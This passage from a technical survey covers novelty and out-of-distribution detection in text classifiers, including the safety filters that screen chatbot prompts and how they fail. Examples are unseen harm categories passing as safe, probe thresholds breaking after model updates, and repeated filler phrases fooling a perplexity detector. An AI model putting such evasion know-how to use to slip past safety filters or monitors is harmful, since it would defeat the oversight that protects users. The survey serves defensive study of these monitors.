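Text length complicates detection. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, adapted several such detectors to the input tokens of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. One detector, combining the spread of the tokens with the largest jump between layers, separated spam from ordinary SMS messages with an AUROC of 91.9%, but only 53.0% among messages of similar length. With the same restriction, the AUROC of an adapted TV Score rose from 52.8% to 80.5%. Jelenić and colleagues report no test with matched lengths, although single sentences are much shorter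 than most patent summaries.

Saghir also built a score from nine features of a text's path through the layers, such as how much the path changes direction, and compared it with the distance to the nearest known texts in the last layer. The table gives AUROC for new topics and intents, with known and unknown texts matched by word count.

| Dataset | Path through the layers | Distance in the last layer |
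|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 68.1% | 90.4% |
| ROSTD | 64.0% | 92.1% |
| SNIPS | 50.9% | 80.6% |
| CLINC150 | 50.4% | 66.8% |
| News categories | 51.0% | 63.8% |
| Banking77 | 52.9% | 57.3% |

The path did worse on all six datasets and was close to guessing on four. These results do not test BLOOD itself, which uses different features and depends on fine-tuning to smooth the transitions for known texts. Saghir used the language model without fine-tuning it on the known classes, which probably also explains why the last-layer distances did so poorly on Banking77.

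## Novelty detection in safety filters for language models

Many chatbots run a safety filter beside the language model. The filter is a smaller text classifier that reads each prompt, and often the reply, and labels the text as safe or assigns it to a category of harm from a fixed list. The security company Sangfor Technologies, for example, uses ten categories, including terrorism, pornography and discrimination. A kind of harm missing from the training data is an unknown class.

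In such a filter, "safe" is a known class that covers everything that is not harmful. A filter trained without examples of gambling advice will therefore tend to label it safe and let it through. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Sangfor's own product, in which a bank noticed that the filter had passed requests for help with gambling.

### Modelling only safe text

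*Trust The Typical* proposes T3, a detector that learns what safe prompts look like and treats anything unusual as a possible threat. It trains on about 40,000 prompts from collections of instructions for assistants, and on no harmful examples. It has three steps:

1. Three sentence encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) each turn the prompt into a vector of length 1.
2. For each encoder, T3 computes four statistics that compare the prompt's position with those of safe prompts, which gives 12 numbers.
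3. A model fitted to these numbers for safe prompts produces the anomaly score. The paper tests a Gaussian mixture, which combines several bell curves, and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the safe data.

For the first two statistics, each of the *m* safe prompts *x<sub>i</sub>* gets a ball *B(x<sub>i</sub>)* that reaches to its *k*-th nearest safe neighbour. Precision is 1 if the new prompt *y* lies in any of these balls and 0 otherwise. Density counts the balls that contain it:

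$$\text{density}(y) = \frac{1}{km}\,\#\{i : y \in B(x_i)\}$$

The other two statistics, recall and coverage, use a ball *B(y)* around the new prompt. Its radius is the distance from the new prompt to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts in the test batch. Recall is the share of safe prompts that fall inside the ball, and coverage is 1 if at least one safe prompt does.

Suppose each prompt's position is a single number, *k* is 1, and the safe prompts are at 1, 2 and 4. Their balls run from 0 to 2, from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 6. A new prompt at 2.5 lies in two of the balls, so its precision is 1 and its density is 2/3. A prompt at 9 lies in none, so its precision and density are both 0.

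Recall and coverage depend on the other prompts in the batch. If the batch contains only the prompts at 2.5 and 9, the ball around 9 has a radius of 6.5 and includes the safe prompt at 4, so recall is 1/3 and coverage is 1. Adding a prompt at 9.5 shrinks the radius to 0.5, and recall and coverage both fall to 0, so the prompt at 9 looks more unusual only because a similar prompt is in the batch.

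With all four statistics, T3 accepted less than 2% of harmful prompts on each of four benchmarks, at a threshold that accepts 95% of safe ones. With precision and density alone, it accepted between 21% and 35%. The other two statistics benefit because the benchmarks supply harmful prompts in bulk from a single source, so the higher figures are probably a better guide to a filter that receives an occasional harmful message among ordinary ones. The paper also tested T3 inside a running language model, scoring 32 requests at a time, but measured only the delay (1.5% to 6%), not the accuracy.

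### What the false-alarm figures measure

The paper defines FPR95 as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but its numbers fit a different measure, the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector flags 5% of safe ones. In a test with 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts, the reported rate is 4.35%, which equals 2 of the 46 harmful prompts but matches no whole number of safe ones. Another reported rate, 22.17%, equals 133 of 600 harmful prompts and again matches no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. The "up to 40x" reduction in false positives that the paper reports is therefore a reduction in missed harmful prompts.

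The table gives results for the version with the support vector machine. The last column shows the lowest rate among the other filters and detectors tested.

| Harmful texts | AUROC, T3 | Harmful accepted, T3 | Harmful accepted, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (social media posts) | 99.4% | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| Davidson (tweets) | 99.1% | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| Civil Comments (comments on news) | 96.8% | 17.2% | 14.1% |
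| AdvBench (instructions) | 95.8% | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| BeaverTails (questions) | 60.8% | 87.6% | 72.7% |
| XSTest (questions) | 58.0% | 87.6% | 73.8% |

T3's results range from excellent to barely better than guessing, and they depend on the encoder. On the OffensEval test, the share of harmful posts accepted rose from 2% to about 40% with larger encoders of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The paper does not explain the increase.

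### Is unusual the same as harmful?

The safe texts in these tests are instructions to an assistant, while the harmful texts in the first three rows are posts and comments. The tests include no harmless tweets, so T3 could score well by recognising tweets, and it might flag a harmless one just as readily. Most of T3's advantage disappears on BeaverTails and XSTest, where the harmful texts are much like the questions people ask an assistant. DuoGuard, a filter trained on harmful examples, had AUROCs of 85% and 84% on these two tests.

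The multilingual results have the same weakness. T3's AUROC on toxic text was between 97.7% and 98.2% in all 14 languages of one benchmark, which the paper attributes to a signature of harm common to all languages. But the paper describes the training prompts as English, and a detector trained only on English may score any French prompt as unusual. A test with harmless prompts in each language would distinguish between the two explanations.

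The paper counts a WildGuardMix prompt as harmful if it is labeled harmful or marked as adversarial. As a result, some prompts that annotators considered harmless count as successes when T3 flags them.

The fairest test of false alarms uses OR-Bench, a collection of safe prompts that language models often refuse because they sound dangerous. T3 reached an AUROC of 93.4%, but the paper fitted this version on 3,500 of OR-Bench's safe prompts, so prompts like these were no longer unusual for it. The result shows that an operator can fit T3 to accept a known kind of odd but harmless prompt, but not how T3 treats a kind that nobody has anticipated.

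Harmful text can also be ordinary. The T3 paper reports that every method scored about 50% at separating preferred from rejected chatbot answers in hh-rlhf, a dataset of human preferences. The two answers often differed by a phrase or a single word, and the preferred ones included lists of profanities. The paper attributes the result to the choice of safe data and argues, correctly, that filters trained on harmful examples also depend on their data. But its appendix lists hh-rlhf among the sources of T3's own safe training prompts, so careful curation is evidently hard.

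An unusual prompt may therefore deserve a closer look, but blocking it for that reason alone would penalise people with unusual requests. The paper suggests passing borderline cases to a model that can reason about what the user wants.

### Searching live traffic for missing categories

Sangfor's production system, SESG, uses novelty to find material for human review. Ming and colleagues describe it as running behind a filter with 1.7 billion parameters since April 2026. It encodes each conversation with BGE-M3 and computes the average cosine distance to the ten nearest training texts:

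$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{x' \in N_{10}(x)}\bigl(1-\cos(\phi(x),\phi(x'))\bigr)$$

Here *φ(x)* is the encoder's vector and *N*<sub>10</sub>*(x)* is the set of ten neighbours. If five neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and five have 0.6, the score is 0.3.

SESG scores each training text against all the others and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. Leaving each text out of its own comparison avoids the problem in Darrin and colleagues' reference set, where every training text would be its own nearest neighbour. About 2,000 of the original 200,000 training texts (1%) therefore lie above the threshold. Live traffic may exceed it more often, because much of the training data was written for particular clients or taken from public benchmarks.

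SESG then clusters the conversations above the threshold and passes only clusters with at least 30 members to Sangfor's security staff, who decide whether each is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise. For each confirmed harm, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless texts on the same topic. Without the harmless texts, a filter trained on gambling advice might learn to block every mention of gambling. A typical round takes about 16 hours, including two hours of human work.

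Between April and June 2026, Sangfor had to add 15 threats to the filter, and SESG handled 14 of them without further human help. Ming and colleagues describe three new kinds of harm in detail. For each, the table gives the F1 of the original filter and of the version retrained on that harm, with harmful texts as the positive class. AdaptiveGuard is a rival system that retrains when its anomaly detector finds something unfamiliar.

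| New kind of harm | Harmful / harmless test texts | Original filter | After retraining | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about which country a place belongs to | 2,034 / 1,795 | 21.6 | 99.0 | 18.8 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 128 / 56 | 61.0 | 99.2 | 70.1 |
| Help with gambling | 357 / 399 | 52.4 | 98.6 | 86.4 |

On gambling, the share of harmful texts the filter caught rose from 42.6% to 98.9%, and false alarms fell from 17.8% to 1.5%. The filter also kept its general ability. After six rounds of retraining, its F1 had risen on five of six public benchmarks and fallen by 0.2 points on the other. The starting scores probably understate the original filter's accuracy, though, because Sangfor drew the test texts largely from that filter's mistakes.

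These results show that retraining works once someone has identified the harm, but they provide little evidence about how well the novelty search works. Ming and colleagues don't credit the distance score with finding any of the three gaps, and they write that such gaps are discovered mainly through customers, as with the bank. They also don't report how many clusters reached the reviewers or how many of those were harmful.

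Distance might not have found all three. AdaptiveGuard's anomaly detector never flagged the false territorial claims or the dangerous safety advice. Ming and colleagues expect their score to do better because it compares meaning instead of surface form. But one of their examples is a question about hot pot in Chongqing that wrongly places the city in South Korea, and an encoder may well put it close to harmless questions about food. Turning on an exhaust fan during a gas leak can ignite the gas, but advice to do so is similarly close to advice to open a window. Both examples are near unknowns, harmful because of a false detail within a familiar topic.

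### Longer texts look less familiar

T3 and SESG encode texts with separate models. Other filters avoid this step by using the chatbot's own hidden states, the vectors it already computes in each layer. One of them, kNNGuard, stores 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples and takes a vote among a new prompt's 13 nearest neighbours in each of nine layers. It is a two-class filter, not a novelty detector, but it relies on the same kind of distance.

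*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tested kNNGuard on texts of different lengths, with stored examples of at most 256 tokens. The table gives the AUROC of the hidden-state score for detecting harmful content.

| Model | Up to 256 tokens | 257–1,000 tokens | Over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.7% | 73.6% | 58.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 70.6% | 62.8% | 52.1% |

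The distances suggest that length itself affects detection, rather than long harmful texts being harder to recognise. With Qwen, on a second dataset that pairs passages with questions and answers, the average cosine distance to the nearest stored examples was 0.71 for short inputs and 0.87 for long ones. A novelty detector with a threshold of 0.80 would accept the average short input and reject the average long one, regardless of topic.

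Storing a second set of long examples, and using it for any input over 256 tokens, raised average AUROC on long harmful content from 55.4% to 72.2%. Scoring the text at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised it further, to 82.8%. This scoring didn't help on the second dataset, which involved checking an answer against a passage, because the answer came at the end and the earlier positions held no information about it.

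A sentence encoder that read only the first 256 tokens was less affected by the length mismatch. Its AUROC on long harmful content was 78.5% even with the short examples, because truncation cut every text to the same length. Truncation works only if the harm is visible early in the text, as it usually was here.

### Thresholds after a model update

Hidden states also change when a developer updates the model. A filter may then still rank texts correctly but flag the wrong share of them at its old threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, so the filter flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new mean and the filter flags about 9%, while AUROC stays the same.

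In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how the false-alarm rates of safety probes change when the underlying language model is updated. These probes are linear classifiers that use the model's hidden states to separate harmful from harmless prompts. Shire and Kim trained each probe on 4,000 prompts, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then replaced the model without changing the probe or threshold. Across 18 tests covering 16 updates, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one.

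Replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with the version trained to follow instructions caused the largest increase in false alarms, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell only from 91.7% to 91.1%. A later Mistral update caused the only large drop in the share of harmful prompts caught, from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC fell only from 97.8% to 97.3%, so an operator who monitored only AUROC would have missed both failures.

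Shire and Kim estimated the false-alarm rate after a model update without new labels. They rescored stored harmless prompts with the updated model and used the mean and standard deviation of the scores. Across 156 combinations of model update, dataset and layer, this check flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a rule based on AUROC. It also flagged about 10% of the other cases.

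Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine tests of the first group. The reset could not restore detection that the update had weakened. In the worst Mistral case, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts after the reset, down from 39.6% before the update.

A detector that measures distances in a classifier's own layers faces the same risk whenever someone retrains the classifier, although Shire and Kim did not test novelty scores. The detector's stored centres and covariance matrix describe the old representations, so the operator has to recompute them from the training texts before resetting the threshold. SESG avoids part of this problem because its distances come from a separate encoder, which stays the same when the filter changes. It still recalculates the threshold after each round, since the training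 set has grown and a kind of harm the filter has learned should no longer count as new.

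## What the methods share and where they fail

The table compares the main methods described so far. "Training data" includes anything computed from it, such as class centres. Most methods also need some texts from known classes to set a threshold.

| Method | Where the score comes from | What it needs | Extra cost per text | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Softmax output | Output probabilities | Almost none | Unknown texts with words that point to one known class |
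| Energy, MaxLogit | Logits | Logits | Almost none | The same texts; energy can also suffer when there are many classes |
| OpenMax | Logits | Training data, sample unknowns for tuning | A few distances | Unknown texts with typical logits, especially with few classes |
| DOC | Sigmoid outputs | Retraining | Almost none | Loose boundaries when known classes are few and very different |
| ADB | Last layer | Training data, training of the radii | One distance per class | Unknown texts inside a ball |
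| Outlier exposure | Softmax output | Retraining with outlier texts | None | Unknown texts unlike the outliers |
| Mahalanobis distance | Last layer | Weights, training data | One distance per class | Near unknowns; classes with few examples |
| Cosine similarity | Last layer | Weights, all training texts | One comparison per training text | Near unknowns |
| All-layer scores | Every layer | Weights, training data | A few milliseconds, more memory | Little gain on new classes from a familiar source |
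| BLOOD | Changes between layers | Weights | Many extra calculations per layer | New classes in a familiar style |
| Likelihood ratio | Token probabilities | A base and a fine-tuned language model | Two passes through large models | Short texts, deliberate misspellings |
| Prompted language model | The model's answer | Class names | About a second | Broad or overlapping classes; no threshold to adjust |

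Darrin and colleagues note that scores from hidden layers tend to perform better than scores from the output, but use more memory and computing time. Hidden-layer scores also depend more on the network, as the image benchmarks in *CORE* showed.

### Doubt, distance and source

An anomaly score can measure doubt between the known classes, distance from the training data, or a difference in source. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues compared a measure of doubt, the MSP of a RoBERTa classifier, with a measure of source, perplexity. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on the known texts and computed the perplexity of each new text. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.215 and a perplexity of 4.6. Because perplexity is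 an average per token, it avoids most of the length problem of plain likelihood.

The mathematics predicts which shift each score should detect. If a text's semantic features *s* and background features *b* are independent, and *b* does not depend on the class, the probability of class *y* is

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(s\mid y)\,p(b)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(s\mid y')\,p(b)\,p(y')}$$

The factor *p(b)* appears in every term and cancels. Suppose the verdict in a review is nine times as likely in positive reviews as in negative ones, and both classes are equally common. The probability of "positive" is then 0.9, whether the words around the verdict are common in the training data or a hundred times rarer. A language model would give the review with the rarer words a much lower probability.

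The experiments largely support this. Perplexity beat MSP on 11 of 12 background shifts, with an average AUROC of 88% against 67%. MSP did better in both tests on withheld classes, scoring 88.8% against 75.4% for perplexity on DBPedia, and 78.9% against 60.2% on news.

Arora and colleagues didn't test distances, but Chen, Bi and colleagues tested them on what appear to be the same news categories and on SST-2 against IMDB. The table combines AUROC scores from both papers. Differences of a few points between one paper's scores and the other's mean little.

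| Score | Withheld news categories | IMDB reviews, with SST-2 known |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.9% | 66.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 83.4% | 69.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers averaged | 83.8% | 97.6% |
| Perplexity | 60.2% | 97.9% |

Distance in the last layer of a fine-tuned classifier behaves much like MSP. Averaging all the layers makes the distance more sensitive to the source of the text, which also affects perplexity. In a test that mixes new classes and new sources, the methods in the bottom two rows would look like better detectors, even though the IMDB reviews contain no new class.

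MSP's weak results on background shift also look less serious given the classifier's accuracy. In the five pairs where accuracy fell by more than 6 points on the new source, MSP's AUROC was between 76% and 86%. In the other seven, where the classifier did about as well as before or better, MSP's AUROC was between 45% and 67%. So MSP tended to flag a new source when the classifier handled it badly, which is often what an operator wants.

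Both scores can fail on texts designed to be difficult. Perplexity is unreliable on repetitive text because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. When researchers added "and true is true" five times to the first sentence of each Multi-NLI pair, perplexity had an AUROC of 19.6%, meaning it usually rated the altered pairs as more familiar than ordinary ones. Arora and colleagues warn that people could use repetition to get past such a detector. MSP had an AUROC of 51.6% on the same pairs and 55.0% on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share many words although the first does not imply the second. Classifiers often learn to treat shared words as a sign of implication, so they label these pairs incorrectly with high confidence.

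### Do the scores measure the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues argue that neither a classifier's uncertainty nor an input's distance from known examples measures what a detector needs. As discussed under the softmax baseline, a classifier can be uncertain about an ambiguous input from a known class and confident about an input from an unknown one. They also argue that distance can fail because the representation may not capture the relevant difference, or may include so many irrelevant differences that the relevant one is hard to detect.

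A small network trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks demonstrated the first problem. It was 95% accurate, but the training task had not required it to tell dogs from cats, and its representations of the two almost entirely overlapped. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

For the second problem, they took four ImageNet classifiers and used sample unknowns to find the directions in which known and unknown images differed most. Computing Mahalanobis distance in only those directions raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But with one of the networks, directions chosen for one collection of unknown images made detection worse on two others, so an operator who doesn't know which unknown inputs to expect can't know which directions to choose.

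To estimate how much information was missing from the representations, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled representations of known and unknown images. They treat its remaining error as unavoidable for any method that uses those representations. Even with a very large DINOv2 model, pretrained on images from the internet, this error was over 5% on near unknowns. The estimate is useful but not a strict limit, because a linear classifier can draw only a flat boundary, and a curved boundary might separate images that a flat one cannot.

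The usual remedies did not remove these problems:

- Adding normalised MSP and Mahalanobis scores helped some networks on photographs of textures, but gave no clear advantage on nearer unknowns.
- An extra "unknown" class worked only for unknowns like its training examples. With keyboards and porcupines as known classes and cups and skyscrapers as outliers, a network rejected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice.
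- Outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes, but cut accuracy by over 10% on images of known classes from other sources or with added noise and blur.
- Measuring a model's uncertainty about its own parameters, for example with several separately trained networks, becomes less useful as known data accumulates. With unlimited data the parameters would be certain, but unknown inputs would still arrive.

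Even a perfect model of the known data would not be enough. In Li and colleagues' example, known and unknown inputs are numbers drawn from bell curves centred on 0 and 2 respectively, both with a standard deviation of 1. An input of −2.5 would look suspicious under a perfect model of the known data because it is rare, although unknown inputs are almost never that low. Ranking inputs by their rarity under this model gives an AUROC of about 86%. Ranking higher numbers as more suspicious gives 92%, but choosing that rule requires knowing that unknown inputs tend to be higher.

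A detector should therefore compare how likely an input is among unknown inputs with how likely it is among known ones. The likelihood ratio from the Mahalanobis section comes closest to this, using a general language model to approximate the distribution of unknown inputs. It did worse than Mahalanobis distance on CLINC150, which suggests that the approximation is rough.

That comparison also suggests that a score can work well without measuring the ideal quantity if unknown inputs tend to have unusual representations, as most of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests did in RoBERTa. Li and colleagues accept that such scores sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, but argue that nothing in the training guarantees it.

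Pretraining may also reduce this problem. The network that confused dogs with cats had learned from three classes of small photographs, whereas a text classifier usually starts from an encoder pretrained on a vast amount of text. Even without fine-tuning, the largest LLaMA model did well on near unknowns among banking requests. Li and colleagues agree that broad pretraining helps, especially if it included examples like the unknown ones. Such pretraining makes the representation more likely to contain the missing distinction, though fine-tuning can still remove it.

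The evidence for the objection comes mostly from images, and the one text experiment was a poor test of new classes. The logic still applies to text, and the confusions between similar intents described in earlier sections fit it well. I would give the objection less weight for unknown inputs far from the known classes, which even simple methods often catch.

### How the test changes the ranking

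Most of the numbers in this field come from researchers testing their own methods. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* is more independent because Baran and colleagues compared eight existing scores on the same RoBERTa classifiers. They trained the classifiers on headlines from seven news categories and withheld ten others. The table gives AUROC for six of the scores. The nearest-neighbours score is the distance to the *k*-th nearest training text, and ViM combines the representation with the logits. GradNorm uses the size of a gradient in the classification head, and DICE keeps only some of the head's weights.

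| Score | Withheld news categories | Tweets | SST-2 film reviews | IMDB film reviews | Shuffled words from known categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 80.1% | 92.9% | 96.4% | 99.8% | 67.6% |
| ViM | 79.9% | 89.2% | 96.0% | 90.6% | 60.7% |
| Energy | 77.6% | 84.8% | 92.6% | 99.6% | 60.1% |
| GradNorm | 77.2% | 81.8% | 90.8% | 99.0% | 60.5% |
| MSP | 74.2% | 74.8% | 84.2% | 96.6% | 59.0% |
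| DICE | 58.2% | 60.9% | 60.9% | 76.6% | 51.2% |

Nearest neighbours came first on every set, but its lead over MSP was 18 points on tweets and only 6 on withheld categories. ViM was a close second on withheld categories but seventh of the eight methods on IMDB. Whether ViM or energy scored higher depended on the set.

Text length may explain ViM's fall. The headlines and the SST-2 reviews average about 10 words, while the IMDB reviews average 231. The other seven scores all did better on IMDB than on SST-2. Since both datasets contain film reviews, the extra length probably made detection easier for those seven.

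The last column gives results for nonsense headlines, which Baran and colleagues made by mixing up the words of all the headlines in a category and cutting the result into new headlines of the original lengths. These belong to no class in any useful sense, but most scores barely distinguished them from real headlines. The classifier apparently relies heavily on individual words, as it did when it accepted the masked request about a water bill, described in the section on CLINC150.

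The settings came from each method's original paper, and those papers mostly dealt with images, so DICE might do better with settings chosen for text.

Earlier sections described larger reversals, in which Mahalanobis distance in a pretrained RoBERTa, Wikipedia outliers and BLOOD all looked much better on text from other datasets than on classes withheld from training.

Tests with withheld classes do not rank the methods consistently either. Energy beat MSP by 3.4 points in Baran and colleagues' test but did much worse than MSP on the scientific abstracts discussed with the softmax baseline. An operator can get better evidence by withholding a few of their own classes, retraining the classifier and comparing two or three scores that take little compute.

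### What AUROC leaves out

All these comparisons use AUROC, which involves no threshold. A working system needs one, and the best choice depends on the share of inputs that are unknown. If that share is *π*, the overall error rate is

$$R = (1-\pi)\,R_{\text{known}} + \pi\,R_{\text{unknown}}$$

where *R*<sub>known</sub> is the error rate on known inputs and *R*<sub>unknown</sub> is the share of unknown inputs accepted. Suppose a strict threshold gives error rates of 20% and 5%, and a lenient one gives 5% and 30%. If 2% of messages are unknown, the strict threshold produces errors on 19.7% of all messages and the lenient one on 5.5%. If half are unknown, the figures are 12.5% and 17.5%, and the strict threshold is better. The two break even at a share of 37.5%. AUROC is the same throughout, because both thresholds belong to the same score.

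The training data contains no unknown inputs, so it holds no information about *π*, the share of live messages that are unknown. A bank can estimate this share by labelling a random sample of live messages, but the estimate will be rough when unknown messages are rare. If 2% of messages are unknown, a sample of 500 would contain only about ten of them. The share can also change overnight, for instance when a competitor has an outage and its customers message the bank's assistant by mistake.

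The harm done by each kind of error also matters. If accepting an unknown message does ten times as much harm as rejecting a known one, the second term should count ten times as much. At a share of 2%, the lenient threshold is still better in this example, with a weighted error of 0.109 against 0.206.

### Predicting the system's own errors

A system can also keep its threshold and estimate which of its decisions are likely to be wrong, so that a person can check them. Erlygin and Zaytsev adapted one such method, Holistic Uncertainty Estimation (HolUE), from face recognition to text. The underlying classifier compares a text's representation with a prototype of each known class and accepts the text if the highest cosine similarity passes a threshold. HolUE scores how trustworthy that decision is without changing it.

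HolUE combines two sources of uncertainty. A text may lie near a boundary, either between two classes or between acceptance and rejection, or it may be vague or oddly worded, so that the encoder cannot place it precisely. An extra part of the network, called SCF, estimates the second source by predicting how widely the text's possible representations spread around its estimated position. HolUE uses both sources to calculate the probability of each known class and of "unknown", measures how far these probabilities have moved from their starting values, and passes the result to a small network trained on examples of the system's errors.

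The measure of success is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). The test removes the least trusted decisions step by step and plots the F1 score of the rest. With *A* as the area under that curve,

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{method}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

The PRR is 1 for a method that removes errors first and 0 for one that removes decisions at random. If the three areas are 0.80 for the method, 0.70 for random removal and 0.90 for perfect removal, the PRR is 0.5.

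On Yahoo Answers, with the threshold set to accept 10% of unknown inputs, HolUE had a PRR of 0.79, compared with 0.17 for SCF alone, which is a weak baseline. Erlygin and colleagues later added MSP and their own new method, MPRisk, to the comparison. The table gives PRR at the same setting. PAN is a test of recognising authors.

| Method | Yahoo Answers | AGNews | DBPedia | CLINC150 | PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
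| SCF alone, second paper | 0.17 | −0.07 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| MSP, second paper | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| HolUE, first paper | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| HolUE, second paper | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| MPRisk, second paper | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.37 |

In the second paper, plain MSP was almost as good as HolUE on assistant requests. HolUE's large advantage on Yahoo Answers came from detecting known texts that the system had wrongly rejected, which made up nearly all the errors there. HolUE detected these with an AUROC of 92%. For unknown texts that the system had wrongly accepted, its AUROC was only 58%, compared with 76% for MSP, so the 0.79 is of little use to a bank worried about answering requests it should refuse.

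MPRisk starts from the same probabilities but scores the particular error that the decision could involve. If the system accepts a text, the text may be unknown or belong to another class. If it rejects the text, the text may be known. With *P*<sub>0</sub> as the probability of "unknown", *P<sub>j</sub>* as that of known class *j* and *ĉ* as the chosen class, the score is

$$u(x)=\begin{cases}\lambda_1 P_0+\lambda_2\sum_{j\neq \hat c}P_j & \text{if accepted}\\[4pt] \lambda_3(1-P_0)+\lambda_4 P_0 N_0 & \text{if rejected}\end{cases}$$

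The last term flags rejections of vague texts, for which *N*<sub>0</sub> is high. Suppose the system accepts a message as "balance" with probabilities of 0.55 for "balance", 0.35 for "transfer", 0.02 for "lost card" and 0.08 for "unknown". With equal weights, the decision's score is 0.08 + (0.35 + 0.02) = 0.45, which is the probability that it is wrong.

Directly scoring errors avoids a flaw in HolUE's measure of how far the probabilities have moved. If three outcomes start with equal probabilities, (0.5, 0.5, 0) is farther from the start than (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), so it looks more certain. But choosing the most likely outcome is wrong 50% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second. HolUE's small network has to learn to correct for this.

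MPRisk's advantage in practice is uncertain. Erlygin and colleagues report a clear gain over HolUE on DBPedia, 0.72 against 0.52, but HolUE scored 0.85 there in the earlier paper. They say they follow the earlier protocols exactly and do not explain the drop. Compared with HolUE's scores in the earlier paper, MPRisk leads only on AGNews and PAN, by 0.02 and 0.01.

Neither method solves the problem of the unknown share. The "mixed prior" in the MPRisk paper's title treats the known classes as separate points and the unknown ones as a continuous range, but the share of unknown texts is fixed at 50%. If a message has a 70% probability of being unknown under that assumption, the probability is only 4.5% when the true share is 2%. The four weights can partly compensate, but choosing them requires labelled errors from a validation set that includes unknown texts. With equal weights, PRR on Yahoo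 Answers fell from 0.66 to −0.15, which is worse than removing decisions at random.

### When detection cannot be learned

More known data would not solve the problem in general. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang and colleagues, 2022) examines when an algorithm that sees only known examples can learn to detect unknown ones, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends that work. By their definition, detection is learnable if the algorithm's error approaches the lowest its family of classifiers allows as known data accumulates. A single guarantee must hold for every combination of known and unknown inputs under consideration.

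Detection is not learnable if those combinations include every possible one, because known and unknown inputs may then overlap. Suppose half of a bank's known messages read "My card is gone" and the other half "Help with my card", while all its unknown messages also read "Help with my card". If a share *π* of all messages is unknown, accepting that wording produces errors on *π* of all messages, and rejecting it produces errors on (1 − *π*)/2. Accepting is better if fewer than a third of messages are unknown, and rejecting is better if more than a third are. The training data looks the same in both cases, so no amount of it can show which choice is better.

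Ruling out overlap is not sufficient. Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable, even if known and unknown inputs never coincide, when the family of classifiers meets three conditions:

- For every input, at least one classifier in the family rejects it.
- There is no limit to how many different inputs a classifier in the family can accept.
- The family has a finite VC dimension, which means that there is a largest number of inputs that its classifiers can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way.

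Ordinary neural networks generally meet these conditions when inputs are vectors of continuous numbers. A finite VC dimension makes ordinary classification learnable, but in detection, any finite training set leaves the status of infinitely many inputs undetermined. Texts of limited length form a finite set, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but there are far too many for a training set to cover. Fang and colleagues prove similar results for AUROC, so removing the threshold does not make detection learnable either.

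Fang and colleagues also identify when detection can succeed. If there are only finitely many possible distributions of known data, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each of those distributions and any margin, however small, a single classifier must come within that margin of the lowest error both on known inputs and on every kind of unknown input that may occur. A bank might well meet this condition if its unknown messages could only be film reviews and maths problems. The researchers also expect success when unknown images differ clearly from known ones in both class and style.

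These theorems concern guarantees across a whole set of problems, so a detector can still work on a particular one. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the requirement that the same amount of data must suffice for every problem. Several of the negative results then become positive, and the paper gives algorithms for the learnable cases. An operator would still have to know, or assume, that their problem is one of those cases.

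### Blocked or frozen

The intents "account blocked" and "freeze account", used throughout as near unknowns, illustrate the limit. Suppose a bank trains its classifier on balance requests, transfers and reports of blocked accounts. "Why is my account blocked?" belongs to a known intent, but "Please block my account" is a request to freeze the account, which is an unknown intent.

The two messages share most of their words but differ in whether the customer is reporting a block or asking for one. No two of the three known classes differ only in that respect, so representing it would not lower the training loss. If the network drops the distinction, both messages get the same representation, and therefore the same score from MSP, energy, OpenMax or any distance measured in the last layer.

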